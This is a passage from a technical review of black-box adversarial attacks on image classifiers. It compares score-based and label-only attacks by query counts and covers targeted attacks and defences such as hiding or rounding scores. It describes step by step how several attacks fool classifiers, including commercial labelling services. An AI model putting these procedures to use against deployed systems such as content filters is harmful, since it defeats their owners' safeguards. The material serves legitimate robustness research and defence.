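| scattered | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | one per number (covered by the proof) | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for the whole square | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per colour channel | random | 91 | 26 |
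| square | one per colour channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| square | one per colour channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the changed pixels together helps most. It cuts the average number of queries from 401 to 153, even when each colour value in each pixel has its own random sign. Using one sign per colour channel then cuts the average to 73. Sharing signs this way saves far fewer queries when the pixels are scattered, as we would expect if it works because neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

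The exact shape matters less. Rectangles of random proportions need only about a quarter more queries than squares. The stripes mainly help with easy pictures, where they cut the median from 26 queries to 11. These differences are larger than chance would explain, since the average varied by only about two queries across runs of the full attack with different random numbers.

### Square Attack against SimBA

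Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared the ℓ2 version with SimBA-DCT and Bandits-TD, using an ℓ2 limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries. The last column covers only the pictures on which all three attacks succeeded.

| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |
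| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 563 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 |
| VGG-16-BN | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452 | 421 |
| VGG-16-BN | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 217 |

On the shared pictures, Square Attack needs roughly half as many queries as SimBA-DCT on all three networks. Its ordinary average on Inception v3 is higher than SimBA-DCT's only because it also solved harder pictures outside the shared set, which took an average of somewhere between 1,900 and 2,800 queries each.

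The failure rates are partly due to the settings. With its usual step size of 0.2, SimBA reaches a length of 5 after roughly 900 queries and can't use the rest of its query budget. A step size of 0.1 would have taken about four times as many queries, which is still within the budget, and might have closed part of the gap.

### Adapting to the picture

Square Attack sets the size of its squares by the same schedule for every picture and chooses their positions and colours uniformly at random. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the schedule and the equal colour probabilities with two very small networks, one that sets the size of the next square and one that sets the probability of each colour. Both take as input how many queries the attack has made and how often recent squares have helped.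 Yatsura and colleagues trained the networks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier and used them unchanged against others.

On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, a learned rule for choosing the size and colour of the squares cut the accuracy that remained after 500 queries from 8.8% to 2.9%. The advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. Across 16 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, the rule lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points more than the best fixed schedule at 500 queries, but by only 0.4 points more at 5,000. With few queries, nearly all the benefit came from the size of the squares, which the rule keeps large for longer when many recent squares have helped. The rule also picks black and white more often than other colours.

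*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces squares with superpixels, whose shapes depend on the picture. A superpixel is a compact group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, such as part of a leaf or a patch of sky. The attack divides the picture into superpixels and goes through them in random order, one colour channel at a time. For each one, it flips the sign of the perturbation and keeps the change unless the margin gets worse. After going through them all, it divides the picture again, into up to four times as many superpixels.

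To check the idea, they kept this search procedure and varied only the shapes, on one robustly trained ResNet-18. Shapes that were both compact and even in colour worked best. They then tested the full method, Superpixel Attack, on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them robustly trained, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. After 1,000 queries, its success rate was on average 2.1 percentage points higher than the best of four earlier attacks, including Square Attack. After 100 queries, the gain was 1.65 points. It did worse only on an ordinary ResNet-50 after 100 queries, where it reached 47.5% and an attack called SignHunter reached 50.1%.

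A gain of two points is a larger relative improvement than it seems, because Oe and colleagues count pictures the network already got wrong as successes. On one robust ResNet-50, the success rate was 48.2% for Square Attack and 51.8% for Superpixel Attack. Yatsura and colleagues tested what appears to be the same network on a different sample, and it got 36.6% wrong without an attack. By that estimate, Square Attack caused errors on about 12% of the pictures and Superpixel Attack on about 15%.

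### Learning from every query

Random search uses only whether a query lowered the margin, and it keeps no record of rejected changes. RIBA, the reinforcement-learning attack that Krone and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the full result of each query. It stores a mean and a spread for every number in the perturbation and draws new perturbations from these. A small network is trained to predict the margin each perturbation will produce. After each query, the attack uses all the earlier results to update this network 40 times and the means and spreads 120 times.

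RIBA computes the margin from the logarithms of the scores, which makes small changes easier to detect. Using plain probabilities instead raised the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 from 107 to 579. For ImageNet, the attack builds the perturbation at 32 × 32 pixels and then enlarges it, so it also searches among fairly smooth patterns.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
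|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA is clearly better only on CIFAR-10. On Inception v3, Square Attack's stripes give it an advantage on easy images, but RIBA catches up on difficult ones. On the hardest 5% of images, RIBA needed an average of 2,069 queries and Square Attack needed 2,779.

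Zheng and colleagues found that Square Attack was the strongest score-based attack that uses random search, but that the best attacks overall combined queries with information from a substitute network.

### Do the gains hold for vision transformers?

The filter argument is weaker for vision transformers. ViT-B/16 cuts the picture into a fixed grid of 16 × 16 pixel patches and encodes each patch separately, instead of sliding small filters across the picture one pixel at a time. A randomly placed square must be at least 31 pixels wide to guarantee that it covers a whole patch. With the standard schedule, Square Attack's squares are smaller than that after 50 queries.

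Square Attack nevertheless fooled ViT-B/16 on 99.9% of pictures, and its average of 204 queries was slightly lower than on Inception v3, so the squares evidently work without sliding filters. But its median was more than three times as high as on Inception v3. Krone and colleagues attribute this to the stripes it starts with, which suit convolutional networks. That is plausible, but they didn't test Square Attack on the transformer with a different start. RIBA's median on the transformer was 23% lower than Square Attack's, but its average was 52% higher.

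Superpixel Attack beat the earlier attacks on all seven transformers in its test. After 1,000 queries, the average gain was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.9 on the five robustly trained ResNets. The transformer design may not explain the smaller gain, because the gain was similar (1.7 points) on six ConvNeXt networks, which are convolutional. Two of the transformers also had convolutional layers at the front, so they are not a clean test of the filter argument.

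An attacker can also match the random changes to a vision transformer's grid of patches. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a label-only attack that applies the DCT to each 16 × 16 patch separately, because transformers are highly sensitive to changes in single patches.

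## How much harder is it to force a particular wrong label?

An attacker who wants a photograph of a bagel to be labelled "grand piano" can't use any of the other 998 wrong labels. The search hardly changes. In the targeted version of SimBA, the attacker keeps a step if it raises the probability of the chosen class t, and stops when t is the most probable class.

The start is harder, though. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.70, the runner-up has 0.20, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 0.10, about 0.0001 each. To overtake the correct class, the runner-up has to gain ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.3 logits on it, while any of the other 998 has to gain ln(0.70/0.0001) = 8.9. If both gaps closed at the same rate per unit of distance, the boundary with one of those classes would be seven times as far away as the boundary with the runner-up.

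The scores also reveal less at first. After a small step, the probability of t changes by about

p_t × (change in the logit of t − average change in all logits, weighted by probability)

If t has a probability of 0.0001, a step that raises its logit by 0.02 relative to this average raises that probability by two millionths. The same gain would raise the runner-up's probability by 0.004. Random search can still use the smaller rise if it sees exact scores. But if a service rounds to three decimals, the attacker sees 0.000 before and after the step, and if it returns only the top few classes, t isn't on the list. An attacker can avoid this by starting from a picture that the classifier already labels t and moving it towards the original, as many label-only attacks do.

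### What a random target costs SimBA

Guo and colleagues picked a random target class for each ImageNet picture. They kept the step size of 0.2 but allowed up to 30,000 directions instead of 10,000.

| Attack | Average queries | Median queries | Average ℓ2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QL | 20,614 | – | 11.39 | 98.7% |
| AutoZOOM | 13,525 | – | 26.74 | 100% |
| SimBA (pixels) | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 | 100% |
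| SimBA-DCT | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

(The running text of the paper puts SimBA-DCT's failures at about 2.5% of pictures, not 3.5%.)

In the targeted test, the pixel version needed on average 4.7 times as many queries as in the untargeted test, and SimBA-DCT needed 6.9 times as many. Their perturbations were also 2.4 and 2.3 times as long, so the query ratios understate how much harder the targeted attack is. By the linear model's trade-off between steps and length, matching the untargeted lengths would take the pixel version about 45,000 queries and SimBA-DCT about 47,000, which is 27 and 36 times as many as in the untargeted test.

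SimBA-DCT was faster than the pixel version on a typical picture but slower on average, because some pictures took it very long.

AutoZOOM estimates gradients in a compressed representation of the picture. Its figures come from its own paper and a different network, Inception v3, so the comparison with SimBA is rough. QL attacked the same ResNet-50 as SimBA and needed 2.6 times as many queries as SimBA's pixel version. It needed 17 times as many in the untargeted test, but that test seems to have been unfair to QL, which used more queries and failed more often there than when it had to produce a random target label. The untargeted task can't really be harder, so QL's default settings, perhaps including a tighter limit on the perturbation, must have hurt its performance.

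Targeted attacks need far fewer queries on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and small pictures, than on ImageNet. SimBA reached a random target class on every CIFAR-10 picture, with an average of 322 queries and a perturbation length of 2.04. The average number of queries on ImageNet is about 25 times higher. In the linear model, the larger number of dimensions would explain a factor of about 7. The rest may be because a random class out of 1,000 tends to be farther away than one out of ten.

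### Square Attack with a chosen label

Square Attack normally minimises the margin, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the targeted version of the margin, which compares t with its strongest rival, wasted queries. They suspect that this rival keeps changing, so that changes made against different rivals tend to cancel out. They minimised this instead:

−z_t + ln(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000))

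where z_1 to z_1000 are the logits. This equals −ln(p_t), so the attack keeps a square exactly when the probability of t rises, which is SimBA's rule.

The targeted attack on Inception v3 used random target labels and started with squares covering 1% of the picture instead of 5%. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries, it succeeded on all 1,000 pictures, with an average of 4,584 queries and a median of 2,859. The untargeted attack had averaged 197 queries with a median of 24, so the average rose by a factor of 23 and the median by a factor of 119. The median probably rose so much because the initial stripes often cause some error on their own, but rarely the one the attacker wants.

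The ℓ2 version did less well. The table shows its results on 200 pictures with a limit of 5 and at most 60,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures counted at full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits-TD | 24.5% | 20,489 | about 30,200 |
| SimBA-DCT | 25.5% | 30,576 | about 38,100 |
| Square Attack | 33.5% | 19,794 | about 33,300 |

Square Attack has the lowest average among successes, but it failed on the most pictures, and Bandits-TD comes out ahead once failures count.

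*GSBAᴷ* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two goals directly by running untargeted and targeted attacks on the same ResNet-50 with the same ℓ2 limits. It compares Square Attack with the paper's own score-based attack, GSBA. GSBA estimates a gradient from low-frequency noise and follows it until the label changes to the one the attacker wants. Then it moves along the decision boundary to find points closer to the original picture.

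| ℓ2 limit | Queries | Square Attack, untargeted | Square Attack, targeted | GSBA, untargeted | GSBA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 85.6% | 8.1% | 94.6% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 30,000 | 96.3% | 22.0% | 99.3% | 62.4% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 98.8% | 35.5% | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 99.8% | 70.4% | 100% | 97.3% |

With a limit of 4, the untargeted Square Attack reached 75.2% after 1,000 queries. The targeted attack needed between 30,000 and 40,000 queries to pass that level, which is 30 to 40 times as many. This is close to the corrected ratios for SimBA.

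All of these ratios are for targets chosen without regard to the probability the classifier assigns them. Tariolle and Yger ran Square Attack on a ResNet-50 with an objective that only lowers the probability of the correct class, and it succeeded on 81% of pictures. The success rate fell to 53% when the attack aimed for a random class, but rose to 96% when it aimed for the class already in second place. A targeted attack can therefore be easier than a badly designed untargeted one if any wrong label will do.

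### A theorem about nearby targets

Shafahi and colleagues could apply concentration of measure to untargeted attacks because all the wrong labels together usually fill at least half of the cube. A single label usually doesn't. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument to single labels in June 2026. They assumed that every class's region fills at least some fixed share V₀ of the cube, however many dimensions n the cube has. The proof goes like this:

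1. If a set fills at least half of the cube, the points more than a distance ε from it have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²).
2. Choose a distance ε₀ for which exp(−πε₀²) is just below V₀, and extend the target region by ε₀ in every direction. The extended region must fill at least half of the cube. If it didn't, the points outside it would fill more than half, and by step 1 the points more than ε₀ from them would have a volume below V₀. But the whole target region is more than ε₀ from them, and its volume is at least V₀.
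3. Step 1 now applies to the extended region, so the points more than a further ε away have a volume of at most exp(−πε²).
4. If the original class has a peak density of U, at most a share U × exp(−πε²) of its pictures can be among those points.

All the other pictures lie within ε + ε₀ of the target region, where ε₀ is about √(ln(1/V₀)/π). Choosing the label therefore adds only ε₀ to the distance, and ε₀ doesn't depend on n. For a fixed mean squared error, ε grows as √n, so ε₀ becomes negligible by comparison.

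ε₀ is not negligible at the perturbation lengths that matter to attackers. If 1,000 classes shared the cube equally, ε₀ would be 1.5, which is 30% of the usual ℓ2 limit of 5 and several times the minimal distance of a typical ImageNet picture for an ordinary network.

### Do all classes fill a fair share of the cube?

The theorem requires a lower limit on the volume of the smallest region. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that the average volume of a region is one divided by the number of classes, but the average doesn't provide that limit.

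A region's volume is the chance that a picture of uniform random noise gets its label. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a similar test using 1,000 pictures of bell-curve noise with the same mean and variance as ImageNet. VGG16 labelled 98.9% of them "doormat", and DenseNet121 labelled 93.6% "prayer rug". ResNet50's labels were the most spread out, but they covered only six of the 1,000 classes. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled every photograph with strong added noise "bottle". The noise in the 2022 test wasn't uniform, so the percentages aren't exact volumes, but the regions are almost certainly very unequal in size.

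The theorem can hold even when regions are small, because ε₀ depends on the logarithm of V₀. A region that fills a millionth of the cube gives an ε₀ of 2.1, not much more than 1.5. But the theorem fails if the volumes shrink exponentially as dimensions are added. For example, a region that covered half the range of each of 150,528 numbers would have a volume of 1/2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ and an ε₀ of 182. Then ε₀ also grows as √n, and the relative added difficulty of forcing a particular label never vanishes. Testing a thousand noise pictures isn't enough to distinguish a volume of one in a million from 1/2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸.

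The theorem also assumes that U stays bounded, but the researchers' measurements suggest that it grows exponentially with n. They acknowledge that both assumptions are questionable for real images.

### The measured gap

They therefore measured the gap on the image datasets they had prepared at four sizes, using exact gradients to attack the most robust network at each size. The table gives the mean squared error needed for 90% success in targeted attacks, divided by the error needed for 90% success in untargeted attacks.

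| Pictures | Target class | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

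The ratio of lengths is the square root of these figures, so a targeted perturbation was on average about 1.5 to 2 times as long as an untargeted one, and up to 2.5 times as long for the hardest class. Targeted attacks were possible for every combination of original and target class. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but fixed it for the targeted ones.

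On Food-30, the average ratio fell steadily as the pictures got larger, which the theorem predicts. On ResynthDB, it ended higher than it began. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations, but the most robust network also changed from one size to the next, so any trend is hard to interpret. Food-30 is the cleanest case because it used the same kind of network at every size, but even there the theorem fits only partly. With a fixed V₀, the theorem allows a fixed extra length, but the measured extra length grew from about 1.7 to 3.2, and the ratio fell only because the untargeted length grew faster.

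### Close by, but hard to find

Forcing a particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, takes a perturbation at most twice as long but 20 to 40 times as many queries. The linear model explains part of this gap, because doubling the distance to the boundary quadruples the number of queries needed at a fixed length limit. The number of classes probably matters too, since the 2026 measurements cover 10 to 30 classes and the ImageNet attacks 1,000.

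The theorem and the measurements also don't show how many queries a targeted attack needs. The theorem guarantees, under its assumptions, that a nearby example exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. The experiments found such examples using up to 5,000 gradient steps each. An attacker with exact gradients can adjust its direction at every step toward a distant class, while random search gets far less information from each query.

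Reza and colleagues' results show that a search can fail even when a suitable perturbation exists. With an ℓ2 limit of 4 and 40,000 queries, GSBA produced the chosen label on 98.6% of pictures and Square Attack on 79.6%. So for at least 19% of the pictures, a suitable perturbation existed within the limit but Square Attack had not found it. After 10,000 queries, this was true of at least 36%.

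## Does it help to return only the label?

A service can stop SimBA and Square Attack by returning only the predicted label, since both need scores. This defence is easy to install and changes no predictions. But the attacker can switch to a label-only attack, so the defence's value depends on how many more queries such an attack needs.

### Why label-only attacks start from a wrong answer

In the earlier example, a picture of a bagel lies 0.2 from the boundary. A random step of length 0.2 typically moves it only about 0.0005 towards or away from the boundary. An attacker who sees exact scores can tell which way it moved, but one who sees only the label learns nothing from the step, because the label is "bagel" either way.

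At the boundary, a tiny random step produces a wrong label about half the time. The label then shows whether the step went the right way, which is all SimBA uses a score for. To reach the boundary, label-only attackers start with a picture that the classifier gets wrong, such as random noise or, for a targeted attack, a photograph of the target class. They query the midpoint between this picture and the original, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. This binary search soon finds a misclassified picture on the boundary, usually with a huge perturbation, which the rest of the attack shrinks.

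The idea is older than adversarial examples. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) points out that researchers attacking digital watermarks in the late 1990s used a detector's yes-or-no answers in this way.

If the boundary were perfectly flat, hiding the scores would barely slow the attacker down. Suppose the attacker tests q perpendicular random directions at a boundary point, with one query each, and adds them up with the right signs. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give the average squared cosine between such a sum and the true gradient in d dimensions:

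(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d

For q = 486 and d = 150,528, the cosine is about 0.045, the same as for the score-based search with 486 steps. If the attacker started again from the original picture and followed this direction, they would reach the boundary at a length of 4.4. This takes about 490 queries plus the binary searches, compared with about 730 for the score-based attacker, who often has to try both signs.

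Real decision boundaries are curved, and the first boundary point is far from the original picture, so the best direction there may be a poor one closer in. The attacker has to keep measuring the direction while moving back toward the original, which probably accounts for many of the extra queries.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked well on ImageNet without a substitute network. Their Boundary Attack goes like this:

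1. Draw pictures of random noise until the classifier gives one a wrong label.
2. Take a small random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original picture. The step is perpendicular to the line back to the original.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new picture. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
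5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps towards the original become negligible.

The attack sets both step sizes as fractions of the current distance to the original and adjusts them by their success rates. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens the sideways step if far fewer do, because the boundary bends too much at that scale, and lengthens it if half or more do. It also adjusts the step towards the original by how often that step succeeds.

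The Boundary Attack is also a random search, but it starts with a perturbation that already changes the label and then makes it smaller, whereas SimBA starts with no perturbation and lowers the score until the label changes. It wastes a lot of queries, because a rejected step has no influence on the next direction. On a ResNet-50, it took an average of 1.2 million queries per picture to converge, although the perturbations became hard to see much earlier.

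### Better directions

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, kept the Boundary Attack but changed how it draws its sideways steps. They used three sources of prior knowledge:

- Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from computer graphics, concentrates the steps in low frequencies.
- A mask makes larger changes where the current picture still differs most from the original.
- The gradient of a substitute network pulls the steps towards a promising direction.

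Each targeted attack on Inception v3 was allowed 15,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 25.89, about five times the usual limit of 5. The original Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of pictures. Adding Perlin noise alone raised this to 57%, the mask alone to 44%, and the substitute gradient alone to 38%. All three together reached 85%, but Perlin noise and the mask reached 80% without a substitute network.

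*HopSkipJumpAttack*, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), uses the rejected steps as well. Each round has three parts:

1. Find the boundary by binary search between the current misclassified picture and the original.
2. Query many tiny random steps around the boundary point. Add up the steps that gave a wrong label, subtract the others, and use the result as an estimate of the gradient's direction.
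3. Move along this direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and start the next round.

The binary search must be very precise. A random probe moves the picture towards the boundary by only about 1/√d of the probe's length, so if the starting point is farther than that from the boundary, the classifier returns the same label for nearly all the probes. With the recommended settings, one binary search on a 224 × 224 picture takes about 26 queries. The number of probes starts at 100 and grows with each round, so 1,000 queries are enough for only about five rounds.

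SurFree, the attack by Maho and colleagues, uses no queries to estimate a gradient. It works in the plane spanned by the line from the original picture to the current boundary point and a random direction perpendicular to that line. If the boundary is flat, it cuts this plane in a straight line, and the point on that line closest to the original lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current point. The attacker therefore only has to search this circle. They try turning by 30°, 20° and 10° in both directions, then use binary search to refine the first angle that gives a wrong label. Turning by an angle θ multiplies the length of the perturbation by cos θ, so 30° shortens it by 13%. If every angle fails, they draw another direction, perpendicular to as many as 100 recent ones.

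This works best early on, when the perturbation is long and a turn can shorten it by a larger fraction. In the flat model with r* = 0.2, the best turn for a typical random direction is about 45° when the perturbation has length 78, which shortens it by 29%. At a length of 4.4, the best turn is about 3° and shortens it by less than 0.2%. In Maho and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, SurFree was ahead at first, but QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that searches fewer dimensions, overtook it at around 3,750 queries.

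### Why the old query counts mislead

Guo and colleagues' 2019 comparison listed 1,665 queries for SimBA, a score-based attack, and between 30,000 and 123,407 for label-only attacks. The ratio doesn't show how many more queries an attack needs when the scores are hidden because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, the two kinds of attack solve different problems. A score-based attack is finished when the label changes, but a label-only attack starts from an input that is already misclassified, so its query count depends on how small the researchers require the perturbation to be.

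Results for the Boundary Attack on a ResNet-50 vary too much for a single number to describe the attack. Brendel and colleagues counted 1.2 million queries to full convergence. Guo and colleagues listed 123,407 queries for an average perturbation length of 5.98, while Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured a median length of 2.71 after only 20,000 queries. These two lengths are not directly comparable, because one is an average and the other a median, and the studies used different images.

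A fairer test compares perturbation lengths after the same number of queries. The table shows the median ℓ2 lengths that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured in 2019 on 100 ImageNet pictures.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt-attack | any wrong label | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
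| Boundary Attack | chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Opt-attack | chosen label | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

Attacks can also be compared by limiting the length of the perturbation and counting successes. With an ℓ2 limit of 5 on a ResNet-18, SurFree succeeded on 31% of pictures after 1,000 queries and 50% after 2,000, while HopSkipJump succeeded on 9% and 13%. The score-based Square Attack succeeded on 75.2% after 1,000 queries on a ResNet-50, with a tighter limit of 4. So around 2020, hiding the scores at least doubled the number of queries needed for a typical picture.

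### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues treat the distance to the boundary as a function of direction and search for the direction that minimizes it. Their attack, ARS-OPT, uses momentum. It estimates the slope slightly ahead of the current direction, where the search is probably heading given its recent progress. A variant, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute networks. They compared average ℓ2 perturbation lengths on 1,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-v4 and a Swin Transformer.

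| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| Biased Boundary Attack, one substitute | 28.44 | 14.19 | 29.37 | 14.08 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| ARS-OPT, all dimensions | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
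| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Much of the progress comes from searching fewer dimensions. On Inception-v4, this cut ARS-OPT's average perturbation length after 10,000 queries from 9.30 to 3.92, though QEBA, from 2020, did slightly better. SurFree looks much worse here than in its own paper, where its average after 10,000 queries was 2.72. The networks differ, and Xu and colleagues list SurFree as searching all dimensions, whereas Maho and colleagues recommend using only half of the possible wave patterns.

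Label-only attacks under an ℓ∞ limit have become much faster. Several of them search only for the signs of the changes, much as Square Attack does. RayS, from 2020, flips the signs in one block of the picture at a time and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at an approximate boundary, without measuring the exact distance to the boundary in either direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DPAttack, which derives its starting pattern from the frequencies in the picture before sending any queries. It then flips groups of signs that follow this pattern.

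Liu and colleagues tested these attacks against a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The query counts include only attacks that succeeded within 1,000 queries.

| Attack | Success within 100 queries | Success within 1,000 queries | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 312 | 226 |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 163 | 97 |
| DPAttack | 66.0% | 97.5% | 131 | 36 |

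They also report only 20.5% for HopSkipJump within 1,000 queries and 21.0% within 5,000. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2019 tests, where the attack's median ℓ∞ length on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so they probably ran it with unsuitable settings.

With a limit of 3,000 queries, the label-only DPAttack fooled the network on every picture, averaging 180 queries with a median of 39. In its own test, with the same type of network and the same limit, the score-based Square Attack also succeeded on every picture, averaging 73 queries with a median of 11. Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the attacker's queries by only about 2.5 to 3.5, though this is a rough estimate because the two tests used different samples of pictures. DPAttack is also newer than Square Attack, but later score-based attacks have improved little on Square Attack in this setting.

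Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial labelling services. With the same limit, DPAttack changed the result for 75% to 100% of pictures, and its successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. As with SimBA's test on Google Cloud Vision, some of these changes may not be serious errors.

Forcing a chosen label is still much harder without scores. GuidedRay (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) first records whether each number is higher or lower in a photograph of the target class than in the original. On ImageNet, moving the original in the direction of these signs reached the target class for 10.1% of the pairs tested, compared with 0.5% when the photograph came from another class. Because most of these directions fail, GuidedRay alters the photograph in various ways and tests each resulting direction with one query until one reaches the target class. Then it shrinks the perturbation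 as RayS does.

With only labels to work from and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of pictures and HopSkipJump on 35.5% after 5,000 queries to a DenseNet-121. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 2,859 queries to reach random target labels on Inception v3 with a limit of 0.05. Increasing the number of example photographs to 30 raised GuidedRay's success rate to 77.4%. Even so, hiding scores protects a service more against targeted attacks than against attacks that seek any error.

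### Rounded scores and lists of labels

A service can also round its scores. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one has a probability of 0.70. A step that lowers the lead by 0.02 logits, as in the 486-step example, reduces that probability by about 0.004. If the service rounds to two decimals, the attacker would see a change after about 42% of such steps, and if it rounds to one decimal, after about 4%. Rounding hides more when the classifier is very confident. In the earlier example with a 10-logit lead, the probability rounded to three decimals stays at 1.000 until the lead has fallen to 7.6.

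The attacker can respond to rounding with larger steps. Square Attack's first squares change thousands of numbers at once, so rounding should hinder it less than SimBA. The attacker can also start at the boundary, where the top two scores are nearly equal and small changes are easiest to see. Since rounded scores normally still reveal the top label, rounding can't hinder the attacker more than hiding the scores would.

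In 2018, a targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed about four times as many queries when the classifier returned only the top class and its score as when it returned all the scores. With only the top label, it needed more than 200 times as many as with all the scores. The second ratio overstates how much returning only the label helps today, because the method was poorly suited to labels. When Brunner and colleagues ran the label-only method under their own conditions, it needed a median of 2.48 million queries, while their biased Boundary Attack needed 5,432.

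A list of the top few labels, without scores, can help an attacker who wants a particular label, because they can see it enter the list before it reaches first place. The list can also make it harder to hide an object, since the attacker may have to push several related labels off it. Brunner and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision by turning the whole list into a yes-or-no answer. To get a person labeled as a bear, they required the top label to contain "bear" and no label to mention a face, skin or a person. This took 346 queries, though the perturbation was still visible. In another picture, they removed every label related to pedestrians in 1,000 queries.

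### What hiding the scores leaves unchanged

Returning only the label does not move the decision boundary, so with enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels can find adversarial perturbations nearly as small as those found by an attacker who has the weights. When Brendel and colleagues let the Boundary Attack converge on a ResNet-50, its median perturbation had an ℓ2 length of about 0.12, calculated from their mean squared errors. DeepFool, a white-box attack, reached 0.11.

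Attacks that use only labels can also get around some defences that make scores or gradients useless. Brendel and colleagues tested defensive distillation, a training method that pushes the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanishes. The fast gradient sign method failed against it, but the Boundary Attack still worked, with perturbations about 8% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10 than against the undistilled networks.

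Returning only the label also takes information away from honest users. A moderator who checks borderline pictures by hand needs the scores to find them, and a company that blocks indecent pictures may want to choose its own threshold. For these users, a service might instead return slightly altered scores, or return accurate scores and watch for suspicious sequences of queries.

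## Can a service mislead the attacker by altering its scores?

Random search uses the scores only to compare the margin before and after each trial change. If the service alters its scores enough to make that comparison unreliable, the attacker keeps changes that hurt the attack and rejects ones that help it. Honest users still get the right label and a rough idea of the confidence.

In the linear model, if a random 30% of the attacker's decisions are wrong, the harmful steps undo part of the gain, so the search advances at 40% of its normal speed. If half are wrong, the search does no better than random noise.

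### Random noise

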